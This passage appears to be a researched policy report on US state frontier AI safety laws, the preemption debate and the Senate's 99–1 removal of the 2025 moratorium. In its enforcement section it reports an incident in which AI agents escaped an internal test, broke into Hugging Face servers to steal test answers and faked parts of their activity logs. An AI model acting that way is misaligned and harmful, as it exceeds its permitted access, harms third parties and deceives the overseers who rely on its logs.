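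The technology industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against the bill for the rest of the year, and a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president announced it would oppose Bores's run for Congress. Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of the bill's text with California's law. Legislators resisted and kept some of their own provisions. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators pass the agreed changes, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

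Hochul's stated reason for the rewrite was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That could justify clearer definitions, but a wish to match California better explains why the maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. The rewrite also removed the ban on deploying dangerous models and replaced the cost test with California's revenue threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the result.

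The new text "closely tracks" California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but it is stricter in several places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. They must describe their safeguards "in detail", while California requires them to describe only their approach. A dedicated office within New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules and charges large developers for its running costs. California has no equivalent. The office restores part of the specialised regulator that Wiener removed from SB 1047 in August 2024.

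### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois brought back the annual audits that California had dropped twice. SB 315 passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to AnIntent. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the law as very similar to California's and New York's apart from the audits. From 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

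Under the Illinois bill, auditors will check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, which is easier than judging whether it took reasonable care, as SB 1047's auditors would have had to do. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, while trade groups raised concerns about liability, standards and open-source work.

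California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets rules for auditors. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". An organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an auditor with a conflict of interest or poor records.

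The law explicitly makes it optional for developers to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. A company that does so gains a modest advantage in court, where the audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write the standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. That month, OpenAI backed bills on independent safety assessments and auditor standards, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

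### The laws beside SB 1047

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as rewritten | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Agency sets criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, and large fine-tuners | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As SB 53 | Frontier developers; audits only above $500 million in revenue | Auditors that seek state designation |
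| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes | No |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | None | None | None | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | None | None | None | None |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
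| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | No protection of its own | Employees | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None for developers |

The laws passed after the veto kept SB 1047's requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, and some of its whistleblower protection. These were the bill's least burdensome provisions for developers. California's new law dropped the 72-hour reporting deadline and compulsory audits, but they reappeared in other states' laws. None of the three states has adopted the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement or the identity checks on customers of computing clusters.

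The shutdown requirement may return. In September 2026, Hochul said that New York could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to be tested. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped an internal test, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that some faked parts of their own activity logs. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

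The law's definition of a reportable incident largely explains why. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if somebody is killed or injured, and another category requires harm from a catastrophic risk. These limits match the September 2025 amendment that confined some categories to actual harm. The fourth category, which fits more closely, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A cybersecurity test is not obviously designed to provoke faked logs, so the state could have interpreted the law more broadly.

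OpenAI itself disclosed the hack and let outside researchers investigate it, but the terms kept them from examining whether the company had responded properly. In August, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not an agent that deceived only its own developer.

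The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). In September, the group said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but no fine under SB 53 has been publicly reported.

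Outsiders cannot easily check compliance, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first official summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

New York has been preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its new office opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

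### Weaker laws or only later ones

One view is that the industry only delayed regulation. SB 1047 would normally have taken effect in January 2025, so the veto delayed compulsory safety plans and incident reports by about a year. Audits will arrive two years later than SB 1047 required. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by "about two years". The number of states with frontier AI laws has since grown from none to three, so opponents who wanted no state regulation of frontier models have lost so far. Lawmakers estimate that those three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework".

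States have dropped, rather than delayed, the duties that the industry fought hardest. Two years after the veto, California, New York and Illinois have all legislated without requiring reasonable care or banning the release of dangerous models. New York's legislature voted for a ban, but the governor had it removed. OpenAI's support for SB 315 and SB 813 suggests that large developers will accept audits of their own promises, but neither law holds them responsible for whether those promises were adequate.

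It is harder to judge how much the missing duties matter. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It might have, because its list of incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But such an event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill's restrictions on dangerous models allowed internal evaluation, so they would not have stopped the test itself. Annual audits might have found the weak containment beforehand, though nobody can know.

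SB 53's defenders judge it by a more modest aim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a way to gather evidence for later laws and calls it "a critical first step". One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's expert group and now works at Anthropic. The paper also calls for California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law was meant to collect evidence of incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which the public learned about because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

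## The argument for one national rule and the replies to it

Three states now have laws on frontier developers, and many more regulate chatbots, deepfakes or the use of AI in health insurance. Supporters of preemption want Congress to override or at least suspend these laws because they think a national industry needs a single set of rules. They were already making this argument when California's legislature debated SB 1047.

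### From a think tank to the White House

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" for AI regulation in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, soon after Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2024. Under his plan, Congress would block new general-purpose AI regulators, licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms. It would also preempt state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Existing civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply to AI, and states would keep control of some traditional areas, such as insurance and education.

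Thierer's pause would have applied to the federal government too, because he also wanted to limit "burdensome new federal AI mandates". He was asking for less new regulation at every level, not for one federal rule.

Thierer's closest precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on online commerce and was made permanent by Congress in 2016. Congress can therefore limit what states do about a new technology without writing a full set of rules for it. But that law dealt with taxes, while AI touches almost every subject states legislate on, as he acknowledged.

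Thierer (2024) presented the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 4 June 2024. A bipartisan House task force later discussed a temporary moratorium on state rules, and Andreessen Horowitz took up that option in February 2025. Writing for the firm in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) wrote that a pause would give researchers time to study the costs and benefits of regulation and leave states free to regulate later.

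In OpenAI's proposal to the White House on 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025) suggested that AI companies could voluntarily work with a federal office on security testing and, in return, receive protection from state laws on frontier model security. He cited SB 1047 as an example, although Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier. He conceded in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress. Google also asked for preemption in the same consultation, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*.

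Three weeks later, Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, urged the House Energy and Commerce Committee to adopt a moratorium. House Republicans put a ten-year version into a budget bill that May.

Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon supported the moratorium through INCOMPAS, a trade association whose chief executive lobbied for it on its members' behalf, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. None of the four would comment on the lobbying, according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon, and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*. After the moratorium failed, OpenAI, Meta and Google pressed the White House and Congress to try again, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported.

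### Why supporters want a single rule

Perault asked readers to imagine a messaging company that had to offer one version of its product in Florida and another in California. Customers might find a different app each time they crossed a state border. Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups, argued in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that inconsistency among state laws is a bigger problem than any single rule.

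Supporters also say that small companies suffer most. Perault wrote that a large platform may have hundreds of lawyers and can spare engineers to adapt its product, while some start-ups lack even one full-time lawyer. Some opponents of the moratorium accept this point. Haykel (2025), writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, agreed that uniform rules could spare small firms high compliance costs.

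The point is much weaker against the frontier laws, because their revenue thresholds exempt small companies from most of the duties. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a threshold based on the model would eventually cover smaller firms, as today's frontier becomes ordinary, and he preferred to regulate companies instead. The revenue thresholds partly address his concern.

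A third complaint is that large states make rules for people who cannot vote there. Kevin Frazier and Thierer argued in Lawfare that SB 1047 would have let California dictate AI development across the country. Vice President JD Vance made a more partisan version of the argument, saying preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future (*Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Schneier on Security, 2025).

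Vance was right about frontier laws, which only Democratic-led states have passed, but wrong about AI laws in general. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that 61% of the states under full Republican control had enacted AI legislation that year by 1 July, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

The national security argument is that the federal government has expertise that states lack. Lehane wanted a single "front door" to the federal government, which could share classified intelligence with companies and test models at secure sites, neither of which states can do. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, thought universal preemption was probably unnecessary but agreed that the case for federal rules is strongest for the development of advanced models.

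The argument about China is weaker. Lehane wrote that state laws help Chinese developers because the laws are easier to enforce against American companies. That is probably true, but it is also true of federal laws, so it is an argument against regulating American companies at all. Perault warned that if state rules slowed American developers, users would turn to foreign products, and he cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong model as proof that this was already happening. But DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, a year before the first state law on frontier developers took effect.

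### What the 1,000 bills were

Lehane cited 781 state AI bills in March 2025. Two months later the usual figure was 1,000, and Thierer warned of the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks" in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*. In 2026 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 bills and described fifty states going in "fifty different directions".

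These totals are accurate, but they include much more than regulation of AI companies. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for its clients, counts any bill related to AI, including bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition and study committees. It also counts bills that help the industry, such as incentives for AI investment. According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), states had enacted 136 of 1,136 such bills by 21 November 2025. Of these laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 placed duties only on public bodies and 26 imposed no duties. Only 26 imposed duties on private companies that build or use AI, and most of these were narrow, such as a California law requiring food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human being.

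Other trackers use stricter definitions and report much lower totals. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect private-sector AI. Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited the International Association of Privacy Professionals' tracker, which is limited to general rules for private organisations. The table also includes the final 2025 totals from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

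| What the count covers in 2025 | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| Anything related to AI, full year | 1,208 | 144 |
| Bills that could affect private-sector AI | 210 | 20 |
| General rules for private organisations, to July | 56 | 6 |
| Safety laws for frontier developers, full year | Not counted separately | 2 (SB 53 and the RAISE Act) |

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the bills behind the claim in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*. He estimated that about 40% were not really about AI and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. That would leave about 60 out of 1,000 bills with such requirements. He thought at most 40 or so bills a year mattered for frontier development and that the great majority of those would fail.

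A count of state laws does not support Sacks's description of states going in fifty directions either. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 state laws passed between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, regulated companies that develop or use AI, and Hayden thought these laws reflected similar concerns.

But the number of state AI bills aimed at the private sector grew from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to figures cited in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Companies have to track bills that may never pass, and frontier developers must obey other AI laws besides the frontier laws. In the first half of 2026, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, and Babwah Brennen found that these laws differ on age checks and parental supervision.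 They are a better example of a patchwork for supporters of preemption than the frontier laws are.

### Obeying California and New York at once

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are a good test of whether state laws conflict, because both apply to the largest developers. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026), so a company that sends both states the same report by then also meets California's longer deadline. A safety framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy California too.

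A company can therefore obey both laws. Neither state's deadline or disclosure rule forbids what the other's requires, unlike the two avocado standards in the Supreme Court's example of a true conflict. The company will have some extra work because it must deal with two agencies, and it may have to report before it fully understands what went wrong. Illinois's audits add a duty without contradicting the other two laws.

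Developers usually comply with several state frontier AI laws by following the strictest provisions among them. This gives them something close to a single national rule, but one written by the strictest states. Critics who complain about a patchwork of frontier laws are therefore mostly objecting to the power of large states to set national rules.

Fu and Phillips-Robins suggested that Congress should override a single state's rule when it is out of line with other states' rules, seriously flawed, and likely to become the national standard in practice. In September 2025 they thought Colorado's AI Act might meet the first two conditions but not the third, and Colorado has since replaced the law with a lighter one. They also worried about the New York bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, which Governor Hochul later had removed.

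### What compliance costs

The most specific figures in the debate come from California's privacy agency, which had proposed rules letting people opt out of automated decisions. According to Reason's *The Senate Is One Step Closer To Passing a 10-Year Moratorium*, the agency expected its rules to cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and about $1 billion a year on average, and projected job losses peaking at roughly 126,000 by 2030. *Reason* took these numbers from two analysts at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that supported the moratorium.

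The agency made this forecast before the rules took effect, so it does not reflect actual spending. California requires such economic assessments for major regulations, and agencies base them on how many businesses a rule will reach and what each will have to do. The proposal also included cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments, and it applied to many kinds of businesses, so the total is a poor guide to the cost for AI developers.

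It also doesn't show the cost of a patchwork, because a federal law with the same requirements would be expensive too. Supporters of preemption would need to estimate how much more companies spend complying with several state laws than they would with one similar federal law. Perault and Lehane offered no such estimate. SB 53 probably adds little cost for the largest developers, since according to Anthropic they already did most of what it requires.

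### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Critics of the moratorium mainly objected that Congress had no federal rule to replace the state laws. Haykel warned of a "regulatory vacuum". Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress has preempted state laws on a new technology, it has usually written a federal rule at the same time.

California set the first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, over the industry's opposition. Carmakers then argued that California was a special case and that no other government needed to act. They asked for a national standard only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own limits. Congress authorised federal emissions rules in 1965. In 1967 it preempted state rules but let California apply for permission to set stricter limits, and carmakers found two standards workable.

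Food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt state labelling laws in the late 1980s, when many states were considering them. Congress gave them a uniform rule, but made it strict and let the states enforce it.

Supporters of preemption can point to genetically modified food as evidence that Congress can act fast against a single state. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on such food, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labels and substituted a far weaker standard. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns about this same outcome, because a weak federal rule that blocks stricter state laws works much like a moratorium.

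A moratorium with no federal rule could also face a legal problem. Fu and Phillips-Robins read Supreme Court precedent to mean that Congress may not bar states from legislating unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. Congress might try to avoid this by giving AI companies a federal right like the one airlines have.

Some supporters of a moratorium saw the lack of a federal rule as an advantage. A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, argued that members of Congress use state activity as an excuse to avoid hard decisions, and that a moratorium would remove that excuse. But history suggests that a moratorium would make federal rules less likely. Carmakers and food companies accepted federal rules because they feared a growing number of state ones, and a ten-year moratorium would have removed that fear for AI companies. Federal regulation also might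 not be lighter than state regulation. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame the federal agencies that regulate nuclear power and medicines for slowing innovation.

### States as laboratories

Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, argued that anyone who wants a learning period should welcome state laws, because fifty states can run fifty experiments at once. He would have accepted a narrow moratorium on rules for developers, but thought states should be free to regulate how people use AI. He compared such rules to speed limits, which do not restrict what carmakers build.

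States have moved faster than Congress and produced some useful results. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills up to June 2026, found that four measures for frontier developers kept recurring. Modest bills that resembled existing industry practice became law, while the strictest failed, and Congress could use the bills that passed as a model.

States are not always well equipped for this work. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied reports from AI committees in 18 states and found that the reports emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks, which they covered briefly and vaguely. The reports are at odds with the claim that states are rushing to restrict AI, but they also give reason to doubt how carefully states design their policy experiments. Others also learn little from an experiment while its results are secret, as California's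 incident reports are.

### How to tell whether a company wants a federal law

A company can oppose a state bill and support a federal one without contradicting itself. It may prefer one strict rule to several mild ones that differ, as the food manufacturers' experience suggests, or think that only federal agencies have the expertise to judge its models. It may also be using the promise of a federal law to avoid any law.

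The federal bill a company supports is the best evidence of whether it sincerely wants one national rule. A sincere company should support a specific bill with binding duties comparable to those in the state law it opposes. It can insist that the bill preempt state laws, since uniformity is its stated aim, but it should lobby as hard for the duties as for the preemption. It could also accept state laws that expire once Congress acts. If it told a state that the science of safety testing was too immature for regulation, it should raise the same objection to federal regulation.

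Andreessen Horowitz has at least said what it wants a national rule to require. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which the firm published, would have developers of powerful models disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, its intended uses and languages, and its terms of service. SB 53 requires much the same information from smaller frontier developers. The firm also wants a federal office to test models for national security risks, but its transparency standard does not include published safety plans or incident reports. If Congress adopted that standard and barred states from requiring more, the largest developers would have fewer duties than they have now.

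OpenAI's early record is not convincing evidence of good faith. The three federal bills it endorsed in 2024 would not have required safety testing, and the federal partnership it proposed in March 2025 was "purely voluntary". *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) contrasted that proposal with earlier calls for regulation by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In 2026 the company supported Illinois's compulsory audits and several California bills while still calling for a national standard. This is better evidence of good faith, because the company accepted binding duties without getting preemption in return. But it did so after the Senate had rejected the moratorium, when opposing every state law no longer looked likely to succeed.

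## The ten-year moratorium of 2025 and its 99–1 defeat

Thierer's idea of a pause on AI regulation reached Congress in May 2025 as a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which both sides called the moratorium. The House of Representatives passed it that month as part of a budget bill. Less than six weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The White House and the Republican leaders of both chambers had backed the moratorium, and it seemed likely to pass on the morning before the vote.

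### Why supporters used a budget bill

An ordinary bill needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents block a bill by refusing to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so they would have needed at least seven Democratic votes to pass a moratorium this way. Budget reconciliation limits debate on certain budget bills, so they can pass with 51 votes, or with 50 and the vice president's tie-breaker. Republicans were already using this procedure for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained much of President Trump's tax and spending programme. If they added the moratorium to that bill, a Republican who opposed the moratorium might have to vote against the whole bill to stop it.

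The drawback was the Byrd Rule, which Weil (2025) explains in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*. Every provision of a reconciliation bill must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to the provision's other effects. A provision that fails this test can stay only if it is a necessary term or condition of one that passes. Any senator can object, and overturning a ruling against a provision takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan adviser on the rules, hears both parties beforehand, and the majority removes whatever she advises against.

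Weil thought the House version would clearly fail. The House had paired the ban with $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its computer systems, which the department could do whether or not states regulated AI. In 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against using the 51-vote route for a higher minimum wage or for legal status for some undocumented immigrants, both of which would have affected the federal budget more directly. Republicans could have overridden her with a simple majority, but their Senate leader, John Thune, had called that "totally akin to killing the filibuster". Supporters therefore had to rewrite the ban as a budget provision to pass it with 51 votes.

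### The House version

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text of the moratorium late on a Sunday night and took it up two days later, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation*. The version the House passed covered every state and local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Hogan Lovells' *US House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement* (2025). States could still have written such laws, but they could not have enforced them for ten years.

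"Automated decision system" was a very broad term. The later Senate text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), defined it as any computational process, including one based on ordinary statistics, whose "score, classification, or recommendation" materially influences or replaces a human decision. That would include a bank's credit score or a formula that ranks rental applicants. In *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), Goodwin expected the ban to affect finance, insurance, education and health care, and listed California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah as states whose existing AI laws it would block. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would probably have displaced, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Fortune (2025) reported that half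 the states already had laws on AI deepfakes in political campaigns.

The House version of the moratorium exempted criminal law. Some supporters said it also exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that do not single out AI, but Weil could not find that exemption in the text. Scott Wiener, whose SB 53 was then before California's legislature, called the proposal "truly gross".

The budget bill containing the moratorium passed the House on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium because members were voting mainly on taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, wrote on 3 June that she had not known the AI provision was in the bill and would otherwise have voted no; a no vote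 from her would have defeated the bill.

### How the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision in June to fit the Byrd Rule. He attached it to BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal programme that gives states grants for internet access. His version added $500 million, which states could also spend on AI infrastructure, and required states to respect the moratorium.

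The committee described this as a condition on funding that a state could avoid by refusing the money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* (2025) that the first Senate text imposed a ban on every state and that its funding clauses only added a penalty. Those clauses stopped the Commerce Department from giving BEAD money to a state that broke the moratorium and let the department take back money it had already awarded. The clause that created the moratorium did not mention money. It barred any "eligible entity", which in practice meant every state, from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The think tank conceded that courts might interpret the wording more narrowly.

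The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, nevertheless approved a version of the text on 21 June. Axios (2025) reported that she did so because the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that parts of the section would have a small effect on the budget, and because Cruz had set aside $25 million for federal purchasing agreements that would get states discounts on AI infrastructure. The new text also called the moratorium a "temporary pause". Her ruling surprised even people who worked on the bill. Obsolete reported that Vice President JD Vance and Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, had both predicted that the provision would be removed.

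Opponents then argued that the text put the full $42 billion at risk, and on 26 June MacDonough reopened her decision. Cruz changed the wording so that the moratorium applied only to states that accepted some of the new $500 million. The table shows the provision's four main versions.

| Version | Length | States bound | Money a state could lose by enforcing its AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May | 10 years | All | None |
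| First Senate text, early June | 10 years | All, or those that wanted BEAD money, depending on the reading | All its BEAD money |
| Senate text after the second review, 26 June | 10 years | Those that accepted new money | All its BEAD money |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, 29 June | 5 years | Those that accepted new money | All its BEAD money |

Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued about the $42 billion until the final vote. Cruz maintained that a state had to comply only if it chose to take part of the $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025). Cantwell said the department could still take back money it had already promised. Both were right about the last two versions. A state could stay out by refusing the new money. But if it accepted any and then enforced its AI laws, the department could "deobligate grant funds awarded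 to" that state, and the text did not limit this to the new funds. The department could also have done so if a state merely failed to certify that it was buying AI infrastructure on good terms. Obsolete found that Cruz's factsheet did not mention the risk to existing grants.

Cantwell also doubted that states could refuse the new money. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, she argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had to approve each state's broadband plan, could withhold approval until the state took it. The amendment neither explicitly authorized this tactic nor forbade it. Her fear had some basis, since Lutnick had revoked some earlier BEAD approvals that month. The administration turned to BEAD money again under the executive order of December 2025.

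### The sums for an average state

If the 50 states had split both funds equally, leaving out the US territories, each would have had $849 million of existing BEAD money and $9.5 million of the new money. The $9.5 million is a fiftieth of the $475 million that would have remained after the $25 million for purchasing agreements.

| Choice | New money | Existing grant | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
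| Decline | None | Keeps $849 million | Enforces them all |
| Accept and comply | Gains $9.5 million | Keeps $849 million | Suspends most of them for ten years |
| Accept and keep enforcing | May lose $9.5 million | May lose $849 million | Enforces them until the department acts |

Each new dollar would have put about 89 existing dollars at risk. The department had not yet decided how to divide the new money among the states, but if it used the same proportions as for the old money, the ratio would have been the same for every state, large or small. A state that accepted the money and kept enforcing its laws would have expected a net loss if it put the chance of losing all the money, old and new, above about 1.1%.

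A state that wanted to regulate AI could sensibly have declined the money, giving up less than $1 million a year over the decade. California and New York, whose rules the moratorium's supporters complained about most, could have done so and enacted SB 53 and the RAISE Act anyway. After 26 June, supporters could therefore no longer rely on the provision to achieve its main purpose unless Lutnick could force states to take part.

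The states most tempted to accept were poorer, more rural and mostly Republican. Obsolete compared Montana and New York, which were due similar amounts from BEAD, equal to 22% of Montana's state budget but only 0.3% of New York's. The new money was much less tempting, since Montana's proportional share would have been only about 0.25% of its budget. But Weil pointed out that in many states a governor acting alone could have accepted it and bound the state for years after leaving office.

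### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic in the Senate. She had long worked on children's safety online, and her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Nashville's country music industry had championed the act. Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Cruz over the last weekend of June, and they announced it on Sunday the 29th.

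The compromise cut the pause from ten years to five. It also exempted any "generally applicable law", and gave as examples laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The exemption applied only if the law addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems.

Critics thought this condition cancelled the exemption. Tennessee, for example, could have defended its ELVIS Act by pointing out that the amendment listed protection of a person's voice among its examples. But a company selling voice-copying software could have replied that a law written to stop AI from copying voices burdens such software by design. More than 130 organisations made this argument about child-safety laws in a statement published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying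 About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. They noted that states had passed many of these laws specifically to address problems created by AI and algorithms.

The text does not settle who was right. It ruled out only "undue or disproportionate" burdens, and a court might have found that the ELVIS Act imposed neither. But the text did not define those words, so states would have had to defend their laws one at a time, with their broadband grants at stake. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought the lawsuits could produce a different kind of patchwork.

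Some of the criticism overstated what the amendment would block. Cantwell claimed that it would block decades-old state laws on robocalls, including an Arkansas law from 1981. But a machine that dials numbers from a list and plays a recording does not obviously use AI or produce a score that influences a decision. She also cited lawsuits by parents against TikTok, Snapchat and Meta. The amendment would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws, but it is unclear whether it would have blocked private lawsuits. Suits by state attorneys general and school districts were at greater risk.

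The Blackburn–Cruz amendment omitted the House's exemption for criminal law, a defect that attracted less attention. A state prosecuting someone under a criminal law against AI-generated intimate images might have had to show that the law met the burden test.

The compromise would not have helped states that wanted to regulate frontier developers, because a law requiring safety plans for the largest AI models applies only to AI and could hardly count as generally applicable.

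### Who opposed the moratorium

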